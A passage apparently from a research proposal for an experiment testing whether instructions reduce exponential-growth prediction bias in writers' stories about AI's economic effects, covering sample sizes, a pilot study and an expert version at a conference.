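Schonger and Sele calculated that they needed 97 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points. A hundred writers per group should therefore be enough to detect a similar difference in, say, the share of societies that raters call largely unchanged. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many writers.

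If the three groups gave equally poor estimates of output, we would learn little about the stories from the experiment, because the instructions would have failed to reduce the bias. This could easily happen, since *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (2020) agrees with Levy and Tasoff that simple nudges are unlikely to eliminate it. A small pilot that measured only the estimates would reveal the problem before anyone had to read 150,000 words of fiction.

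Ordinary writers may also differ from the few people who publish influential scenarios, so it would help to run a smaller version of the experiment with economists and AI researchers. The *Conference Report* on Threshold 2030, a meeting about AI's economic effects, says that experts received three scenarios of AI progress and built imagined worlds around them. Researchers could run the experiment at a similar meeting by giving each group a different description of the same growth.
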